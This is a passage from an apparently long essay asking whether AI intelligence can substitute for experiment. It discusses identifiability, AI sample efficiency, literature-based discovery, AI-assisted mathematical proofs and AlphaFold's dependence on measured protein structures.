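Air makes the attraction even harder to detect. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times the attraction between the two apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal argues that such a measurement has to be set up deliberately.

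The frames also fit many theories besides Newton's. The ground might exert a constant force on everything above it, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built general relativity partly on the observation that a person in a small closed room cannot tell such acceleration from gravity. The webcam also could not show how gravity weakens with distance, because an apple that falls one metre gets only about one part in 6.4 million closer to the Earth's centre. During the fall, the pull would grow by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five under an inverse-cube law. The evidence that separated Einstein's theory from Newton's came from telescopes, which showed a small drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

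At the end, titotal revealed that his pictures of an apple and a field of grass were both computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity. This shows that such pictures can exist without gravity, though a clever observer might still infer that somebody modelled them on real apples and grass.

Yudkowsky's weaker claim could still be true. At the speed of a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same motion, so the video gives no reason to reject either. A mind that knew every branch of geometry might well have both on its list of hypotheses. But listing a hypothesis takes only thought, and a mind that lists every simple law will list the right one along with a huge number of wrong ones. To have grounds for believing the right one, it needs observations that the wrong ones fail to predict. A good list still helps an experimenter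 decide what to measure. But Kelly's premise 2 is about grounds for belief, and a doctor cannot give patients a treatment for aging merely because the theory behind it is on a list of possibilities.

### Identifiability

titotal argues that averaging over billions of videos might not reveal the gravitational attraction between apples, because wind is not perfectly random. Random gusts would cancel out, but two apples side by side may alter the flow of air so that it pushes them very slightly together. More videos would then give a more precise measurement of the combined effect of air and gravity, without showing how much of it was due to gravity.

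This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of the available kind of data could distinguish between two hypotheses. The problem is common in medicine. Suppose the records of a million people show only whether each person took a certain daily pill and whether they died within five years. Half of them took the pill, and 10 percent of that half died, compared with 20 percent of the others.

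In the protective story, the pill halves the risk of death, and people choose to take it for reasons unrelated to their health. In the healthy-user story, the pill does nothing. Half the population is robust, with a 10 percent risk of death, and the other half is frail, with a 20 percent risk. The robust look after themselves and all take the pill, none of the frail do, and nobody recorded who was robust.

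| Deaths within five years | Protective story | Healthy-user story |
|---|---|---|
| Records: people who took the pill | 10% | 10% |
| Records: people who did not | 20% | 20% |
| Randomised trial: pill group | 10% | 15% |
| Randomised trial: group without the pill | 20% | 15% |

Bayes's rule shows why more records do not help:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data in one story / probability of the data in the other)

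Any given set of records is as probable under one story as under the other, so the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. Ten billion more records would only make the estimates of 10 and 20 percent more precise. Even Solomonoff induction would keep its starting weights, which favor whichever story has the shorter program.

An experimenter can decide between the stories by tossing a coin for each of 2,000 volunteers, giving the pill to about half of them and waiting five years. If the pill protects, she will see about 100 deaths in the pill group and 200 in the other. If it does nothing, she will see about 150 in each, because the coin tosses spread robust and frail people roughly evenly between the groups. Chance would rarely make the groups differ by more than about 30 deaths. Greater intelligence would not have extracted the answer from the records, and it would not shorten the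 five-year wait.

The definition refers to a particular kind of data, and other kinds might reveal more. If doctors had also recorded how fit each person was, an analyst could compare equally fit people. If a factory fire had cut off one region's supply of pills for several years, it would have worked much like the coin. A superintelligence might notice such accidents where people had overlooked them, or it might know enough chemistry to show that the pill could not work. So all existing records combined may answer a question that one set leaves open. Kelly did not rule out that combined records could do this for aging, but his critics would have to identify such records.

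Real research runs into the same obstacle. The psychologist Michael Frank studied how fast children's vocabularies grow, using a model whose parameters cannot be identified from surveys that measure each child only once, however many children take part. He therefore used data only from children whose parents had filled in a vocabulary form at least three times (Frank, 2026, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*).

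### How efficiently AI models learn today

A learner may still miss the answer to a question that the data can settle. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each observation, and an experiment with simulated planets shows how low it can be. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on the orbits of ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different nonsensical formulas, three of which did not include the distance to the sun.

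Part of that test was unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's orbit cannot reveal its mass because the mass hardly affects the path. The orbits do show how the pull changes with distance, though, and the transformer missed that too. *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from 2026, supports the view that the learner was at fault. It reports that a transformer can learn the Newtonian model if its designers build in a few general assumptions, for example that nearby points in space are similar and that the next position depends on the recent past. With these assumptions, which contain very little physics, the transformer found the law instead of memorising orbits.

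Language models also need far more data than people. According to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), a child hears roughly 10 million to 100 million words in early development, while many large models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

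Patel also argued that bigger models will not close the gap. He used a formula that researchers had fitted to the prediction error of language models:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes only the middle term. With the published constants, developers could then reach the same error with about a tenth of the data, but people seem to need thousands to millions of times less. The calculation applies only to models of current design.

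Frank's study suggests one way in which children differ from language models. He analysed data on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese and found that they needed fewer repetitions to learn a new word as they grew older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" in one visit to the zoo. Small GPT-2-style models, which use a design from 2019, didn't speed up in this way when Frank trained them on speech to children. Because these models were small and their design is old, the results don't show how today's largest models learn after training.

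*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most comparisons of this kind are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent about sixteen years learning about objects, motion and other people, while the network often starts from nothing. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game. Players given the normal version finished in under two minutes, while those given the disguised version took more than twenty. Much of people's speed at such games therefore comes from what they already know. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that nobody can yet give a general-purpose program eighteen years' worth of varied experience and then teach it to drive in thirty hours. Patel had raised a similar difficulty, that people born blind or deaf take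 in much less sensory data but are just as intelligent.

For Kelly's question, the amount of training matters less than how much evidence a trained system needs when it encounters something new. New games with hidden rules test this fairly directly. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people on such games. On the levels they won, the models took about as many steps as people to reach their first win. But the models solved only 11 to 65 percent of the levels, compared with 75 percent for people, and the models had received some general hints.

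Stronger models do better. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty text games with deliberately odd rules. In one, a worker earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average best score of 80.1 and averaged 61.0 over all its attempts. The top human results were 84.3 and 53.5, a higher peak but a lower average. Li and colleagues selected those results by peak score, so the typical player presumably did worse. The agents' logs also show familiar mistakes in experimental method. Weaker models changed several things at once and could not tell which had mattered, and some agents stopped exploring once they had a strategy that partly worked.

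ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, comes closest to testing whether thinking can replace experiments, because it counts a player's actions but not the thinking between them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases its human standard on people playing each game for the first time. The official score squares the ratio of human to machine actions, as *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) explains, so a machine that uses twice as many actions on a level gets a quarter of the credit. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system, built on GPT-5.6, that writes programs representing each game's rules. On the 183 public levels, it used 45.3 percent as many actions as the human standard, and on 22 of the 25 games it equalled or beat the best human attempt on record.

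The system thus learned the rules from less than half as many trials as people, at least in games its developers could study. But people designed these games for other people to solve, and every action gets an immediate and reliable response. A biologist who tests a treatment for aging may wait years for a result, and it may be ambiguous.

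## Discoveries made without new experiments

Kelly's second premise concerns whether a clever enough reader could draw new knowledge from trials that other people have already published, unlike players of hidden-rule games, who learn from their own trials. The reader would have to find a hypothesis and then confirm it. People have often found good hypotheses without new experiments, and AI systems now do so too, but outside mathematics, confirming them has nearly always required new measurements.

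### Swanson's two literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that libraries contain "undiscovered public knowledge". One group of researchers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Neither reads the other's journals, so nobody notices that A may affect C.

His example was Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which the small arteries of the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold and the skin turns white and numb. The reasoning has four steps:

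1. Read the papers on the disease and list what is abnormal in the patients. In Raynaud's syndrome, researchers had reported thick blood, platelets that clump easily and arteries that narrow too readily.
2. Search for anything that changes those abnormalities. Papers on dietary fish oil reported that it makes blood flow more easily, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels.
3. Check whether anyone has already made the connection. Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on similar blood changes and Raynaud's syndrome, and found that the two groups did not cite each other.
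4. State the missing conclusion, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

Swanson discovered this example partly by accident and later turned the steps into a search procedure. In 1988 he used it to find eleven neglected connections between magnesium and migraine.

He did no laboratory work, but nearly every fact he used came from a laboratory or a clinic, where researchers had fed people fish oil and measured their blood. His conclusion could have been false even if every paper was right, because thick blood might be a by-product of Raynaud's syndrome, in which case thinning it would not help. The procedure also produces far more hypotheses than anyone can test. Pairing 5,000 diseases with 5,000 substances gives 25 million pairs, and many of them share an intermediate such as inflammation or blood pressure. A more intelligent reader would be most useful for picking out the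 few pairs worth a trial.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran the fish-oil trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease. When the doctors exposed these patients to cold after six and twelve weeks, five of the eleven on fish oil no longer had an attack, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

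This is weak confirmation. If fish oil did nothing and six of the twenty patients improved anyway, at least five of them would be in the fish-oil group by chance about one time in eight. The doctors also had their own reason for trying fish oil, its effect on blood vessels, and may well have reached the idea without Swanson. In a letter to a journal of information science, Swanson cited the trial as support for his broader point that related literatures that don't refer to each other are a potential source of new knowledge. The trial does support that, but testing the fish-oil idea took new patients and several months.

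Sometimes a complete answer has already been published but overlooked. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that he marks a problem "open" when he personally doesn't know a solution. OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim, but the model had still found papers Bloom had missed. The mathematician Terence Tao thought such searches were the most immediate use of AI in his field.

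### The Higgs boson

The history of the Higgs boson is a good test of Kelly's claim that physicists without a collider "will know nothing new". In 1964 several physicists learned something important about particles by thinking. The theories they favoured seemed to require force-carrying particles to have no mass, but the weak nuclear force has such a short range that its carriers must be heavy. The physicists proposed a field that fills all of space and gives these particles their mass. Peter Higgs pointed out that the field should have its own particle. In July 2012, 48 years later, two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider announced that they had discovered it.

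The theory did not give the Higgs boson's mass, but theorists could tell the builders of the collider where to look. They calculated that without the Higgs, or something in the same role, the equations would give probabilities above 100 percent for certain collisions at energies of around 1,000 gigaelectronvolts. Something new therefore had to appear at energies the collider could reach. Experiments at an earlier collider had already ruled out masses below about 114 gigaelectronvolts, and the particle's mass turned out to be 125.

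Kelly is therefore wrong if a precise, well-founded prediction counts as new knowledge, but he has a better case if knowledge requires confirmation. Before the Higgs boson was found in 2012, some physicists defended theories without it, and existing data could not rule all of them out. Supersymmetry, an idea from the 1970s, gives every known particle a heavier partner. Many theorists expected the collider that found the Higgs to find some of these partners too, but it has found none. In 2000 a physicist could have given good arguments for both predictions, but she could not have worked out by further argument that only the Higgs would be found at CERN.

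### Hypotheses from AI systems

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, which uses language models to do Swanson's kind of search. Several copies of Gemini 2.0 take different roles. One reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another criticises them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs, as in a tournament, and reworks the winners.

The best-known test came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London. They study stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage shell has a head, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. These stretches of DNA make their own heads but no tails. The same ones turn up in very different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because each tail fits only a narrow range of hosts. Years of experiments had shown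 the group that the heads can take tails from many kinds of phage, but it had not yet published this result. Penadés asked the co-scientist how the same DNA could reach such different species. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses, with the group's answer at the top.

People soon disputed how much of that answer was new. New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described how these stretches of DNA steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could steal tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The system may have succeeded because it ignored that restriction. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published, but separately, and said the system had put them together.

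By that account, the co-scientist did what Swanson did, in two days. This is a real achievement, since the specialists who wrote the 2023 paper had not seen the connection. Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his group years. That is plausible, because a good first guess spares researchers many experiments on bad ones. But he knew the top hypothesis on the list was right only because his laboratory had already confirmed it. Without those results, he would have had to test several reasonable hypotheses.

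In May 2025, the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse presented Robin, a system that went from hypotheses to experiments, though people did the laboratory work. FutureHouse used it to study dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows the debris that light-sensitive cells shed. Robin searched the literature and suggested looking for a drug that would make this layer swallow more. It listed candidates, and the researchers tested the most promising on cells in dishes.

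Robin analysed the results and found that Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, had worked. It proposed measuring which genes the chemical switched on, then suggested a further round of drugs. These included ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked better than Y-27632, and FutureHouse said nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration before. The project took about two and a half months.

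Robin's best candidate thus came from the second round of tests, after the results of the first. These serial steps fit Kelly's account of research better than the story in which an AI gets everything right in one order. The steps were short because cells in a dish respond within days. FutureHouse had not shown that ripasudil preserves anyone's sight. Macular degeneration develops over years, so a trial that showed this would take far longer than the rest of the project.

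In a third case, it is unclear what the AI contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude's contribution was small if those findings contained the main idea, but if they contained only measurements, Claude may have noticed something in them that the group had not. Either way, the case is little evidence of what a machine could have found in published papers alone, because the announcement followed four years of work on the system.

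### Mathematics

Kelly's argument does not apply to mathematics, because mathematicians can prove theorems from axioms and check the proofs without experiments. The usual axioms leave some questions undecided, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, and more thought cannot settle these without new axioms.

In some ways mathematics reverses Kelly's argument, because checking cases there cannot replace a proof. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann suspected that all of them lie exactly on its centre line. Computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026). A biologist would consider that overwhelming evidence, but it left the question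 open for mathematicians, because there are infinitely many zeros and only a proof covers them all.

Computers can now check proofs as well. A mathematician or an AI writes a statement and every step of its proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. The program cannot check whether the statement in code means what people think it means. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, considers Lean a robust checker but gives this warning in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

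On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased AI model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6 percent of all those the model tried. OpenAI reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive reasoning service at the time.

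About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a slightly different figure from OpenAI, whose representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that about half the results lacked full verification. Leech and his co-authors wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

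The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised fourteen others. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The blogger thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

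People have checked the manuscripts much more slowly than they were produced. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

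The most important result is a proof by OpenAI's model that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the critical strip on each side. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude only a sliver whose width shrinks towards zero. The proof has a Lean version, and the theorem's statement there is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for a hidden change of meaning. By 19 October, the specialists who had reviewed the proof generally agreed that it was correct.

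A month later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis after working on it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups declared full confidence in it the next day. They had run several proof-checkers, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

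Confirming a proof of a 167-year-old problem thus took about a day. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, moved at a similar pace. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. Believers in a sudden singularity expected this speed in every field. At least some mathematical problems can now be solved this quickly, because finding and checking a proof doesn't require waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond.

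Even after a proof has been checked, people have to decide what it establishes. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier-Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

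A sharper disagreement concerns Yang-Mills theory, the framework that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, meaning its equations are mathematically sound. OpenAI had convened a committee of five physicists, who compared the Lean statement with the problem and said they were satisfied, but did not claim to understand the full proof. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, did not dispute the proof's steps but objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

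The outcome matters less for physics than for mathematics. Physicists already trusted Yang-Mills theory because its predictions match their measurements extremely well. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted it would change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

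OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of "completions of the Standard Model", the current theory of particles. Woit suspected that this meant minimal SU(5), a theory he said disagrees with experiment. Minimal SU(5) predicts that protons decay, rarely but often enough for a large detector to record. In the 1980s physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water deep underground for the flashes that such decays would produce, and saw none. A proof could show that the theory has no contradictions, but physicists needed the experiment to learn that it does not describe the real world.

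## AlphaFold and the experiments behind it

In the scenario Kelly mocked, the imagined machine spends a few hours on protein folding. A real AI has since done something close to that step. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Kelly's critics can claim that intelligence solved a problem biologists had been unable to solve for fifty years, but his defenders can answer that the network learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had already determined by experiment.

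### The protein-structure problem

Cells build proteins from twenty standard amino acids, and a typical chain has a few hundred of them. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unravelled an enzyme in a test tube and saw it fold back into its working shape by itself. For many proteins, then, the sequence of amino acids and the laws of physics determine the shape. The protein structure prediction problem is to work out the shape from the sequence.

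In principle, a protein's shape can be calculated without new experiments, because physicists know the relevant laws. The difficulty is the number of possible shapes. A simplified chain of 100 links, each of which can bend in three ways, has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked ten trillion every second would need more than 10^27 years. Real proteins fold quickly because the forces between their atoms steer them, but a simulation has to follow those forces from one instant to the next. Jumper, Evans and colleagues wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that this approach had proved very hard even for medium-sized proteins, because the simulations take too much computing and the models of the forces are not accurate enough.

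Biologists therefore measured structures one at a time. In the 1950s John Kendrew's group in Cambridge extracted a protein called myoglobin from sperm whale muscle, grew crystals of it and photographed the pattern of spots that X-rays made as they passed through. The film recorded how bright each spot was but not how the waves lined up. To work that out, the group had to soak heavy atoms into the crystals and repeat the measurements. Methods have improved enormously, but Jumper and colleagues wrote that a single structure still takes months to years of work.

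### How AlphaFold 2 works

The network relies on a clue from evolution, which is that two positions in a protein that change together across many species may lie close to each other in the folded chain. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes position 80 positive would repair it. Related proteins in different species will therefore tend to have opposite charges at these positions, though which one is positive can vary.

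AlphaFold 2 turns such clues into a structure in four steps:

1. Software searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein. It lines them up in a table, with a row for each relative and a column for each position, and looks up a few known structures of similar proteins if there are any.
2. The network builds a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, that represents how the two are placed relative to each other. Its 48 processing blocks pass information back and forth between the tables.
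3. Each block also pushes the pairs towards agreement. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.)
4. The last part of the network treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them until they form a structure. It then runs the result through the whole process again several times, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

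Jumper and colleagues trained the network on proteins of known structure, adjusting it to reduce the distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures, and were all at least two years old by the time of the blind test. Training took about eleven days on 128 specialised processor cores.

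The team also got more out of the data by training the network on some of its own predictions. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 proteins whose structures nobody had measured. The team kept the most confident predictions, mixed them with the measured structures and trained the network again from scratch. This improved its accuracy considerably without any new measurements. It is a small example of what Kelly's critics have in mind, although the early version could make useful predictions only because it had learned from measured structures.

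### The result at CASP14

The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Its organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet published, and independent assessors later compare the predictions with the measured structures. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and methods still could not predict difficult proteins accurately. Accuracy rose sharply in 2018, when DeepMind entered the first version of AlphaFold, and again in 2020 at the fourteenth round, CASP14.

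One way to score a prediction is to lay it over the measured structure and find the distance d between the predicted and true positions of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. After leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent of the n atoms, the scorer calculates

error = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8. The organisers' main score, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment.

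These figures are for protein domains, the compact sections that make up many proteins, and are somewhat better than a user could expect for a whole protein. Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on 3,144 whole chains whose structures laboratories had published after the training data ended, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångströms.

CASP14 comes close to a fair test of what better thinking adds when the data stay the same. Every group could use the same public archive, and the structures in AlphaFold 2's training set were all public by 30 April 2018, before the previous round of the contest. The network could also use newer structures for comparison, but most of its lead came from a better design and a lot of computing power. However, DeepMind's researchers did the thinking, over several years, and they tested their ideas on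 computers as they went.

### What the data cost

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*. It held about 140,000 when AlphaFold 2's training set closed in 2018. By October 2026 it had more than 250,000, contributed by some 60,000 researchers, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*.

Several groups have estimated the cost of repeating this work. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* put it at $1 billion to $10 billion when the archive held nearly 90,000 structures, with each structure costing about $70,000 in efficient laboratories. *Impact*, a page from the archive's American partner, RCSB PDB, cites a 2017 Rutgers University analysis that put it at $12 billion. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* gives a later figure of about $19 billion, and *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank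 Molecule of the Month* (Iwasa, Goodsell and colleagues, 2025) gives more than $23 billion for over 230,000 structures.

The totals depend heavily on the average cost per structure. RCSB PDB assumes $100,000, which comes to $23 billion for 230,000 structures. Repeating the work would also be easier than doing it the first time, because researchers would know which proteins form good crystals and under what conditions.

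Most of the work done over that half century did not have to be done in sequence. A laboratory can measure one protein without waiting for the structure of another. With the methods of 2018 and enough money, thousands of laboratories could have rebuilt most of the archive in a few years. Developing those methods took longer, because physicists and biologists had to create stronger X-ray sources, better detectors and better ways of producing proteins, partly by learning from earlier attempts. Kelly can fairly count the structures as experiments that no amount of thought could have replaced, but those experiments did not require all 47 years.

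Each additional prediction costs almost nothing. Jumper and colleagues report that the network takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids, and about two hours for one of 2,500. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, the shorter prediction costs five cents, while RCSB PDB assumes that an experiment costs $100,000. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports that DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 214 million sequences. Spreading the cost of a $20 billion archive across those predictions would add less than $100 to each.

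After decades of work, the structures found by experiment covered 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). AlphaFold 2 produced confident predictions for 58 percent. Part of the remainder has no fixed shape to predict.

### What AlphaFold still gets wrong

AlphaFold 2 needs related protein sequences to compare. Its accuracy falls substantially when its search finds fewer than about 30, while those beyond the first hundred add little. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* says AlphaFold 2 often makes poor predictions for orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, and antibodies, which vary too much. The sequences it searches come from laboratory work. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence collections from the search, the average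 CASP14 score dropped by 6.1 points, and the scores for a few proteins dropped by more than 20.

Many proteins also move as they work, and some switch between two quite different folds. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested AlphaFold 2 and its successor on such proteins. In about 280,000 attempts, the programs found both folds for only one of seven proteins outside their training data. They did better on proteins whose two folds were probably both in the archive, which suggests that their success came partly from memorization.

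Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters of the US National Cancer Institute reported in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 could predict a normal fold for a protein that a single mutation had destabilised. Changing one amino acid hardly alters the list of related proteins, so the network gets nearly the same input. The archive has few examples that could correct the error, because proteins that fail to fold rarely form crystals, and adding more structures of the usual kind would not fill that gap.

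For drug designers the main question is how a protein binds a small molecule. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in 2024 to predict proteins together with drugs, DNA and other partners. It learned from the same archive, in a copy from January 2023, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. Independent tests in 2025 gave mixed results:

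- Michael Gilson and colleagues assessed predictions for drug-like molecules from the CASP round of 2024. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.80 out of 1 for the position of the molecule, and the best human groups scored 0.69. But when the entrants ranked molecules by how strongly they bind, the best correlation with experiment was 0.42, although errors in the measurements would have allowed about 0.73. Giving the entrants the true structures did not help.
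- Peter Škrinjar and colleagues in Basel collected 2,600 measured structures of proteins with bound molecules, all newer than the training data, in a test called Runs N' Poses. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs did well on cases that resembled their training examples and much worse on unfamiliar ones. The team concluded that the programs largely memorise how molecules bind.
- Matthew Masters and colleagues, also in Basel, altered a protein so that it should no longer hold its usual partner, the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They replaced the amino acids that grip ATP, in one version with bulky ones that fill the space. AlphaFold 3 still put ATP in much the same place.

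The altered proteins are the clearest evidence that AlphaFold 3 had not learned the physics. A chemist would see at once that the molecule no longer fits them. AlphaFold 3 resembles the transformer that predicted planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity. A better learner might do more with the same structures.

Drug companies are trying both better models and more data. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3 that it said was more than twice as accurate on a hard test of unfamiliar cases. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* identifies the test as Runs N' Poses and notes that nobody had independently replicated the result. Other companies blame AlphaFold 3's weakness on the archive, which contains too few examples of proteins with drugs attached. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* describes a plan by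 several of them to train a model on thousands of additional structures from their private collections. These data also already exist, but no outsider, however intelligent, could have reasoned from them without access.

### Effects on laboratories and drug programmes

AlphaFold has made some experiments quicker. A predicted structure can give crystallographers a first guess at how the X-ray waves line up, often without the heavy atoms that Kendrew's group needed. It also helps microscopists fit a chain of amino acids into a blurred three-dimensional image. Jumper and colleagues reported both uses in 2021.

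AlphaFold has not replaced the experimenters. The archive of experimentally determined structures grew from nearly 200,000 in August 2022 to more than 250,000 in October 2026, or about 12,000 a year. The Innovation Growth Lab, a science policy research group, estimated in 2025 that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more new structures to the archive, and that these are more likely to differ from known ones. Productive laboratories may have adopted the program sooner, which could explain part of the difference. In a survey for EMBL-EBI's *EMBL EBI impact report 2026* (2026), 71 percent of more than 2,500 respondents said that without the institute's databases their work would be impossible or need much more time or effort. EMBL-EBI hosts AlphaFold's predictions, but the survey covered all its data.

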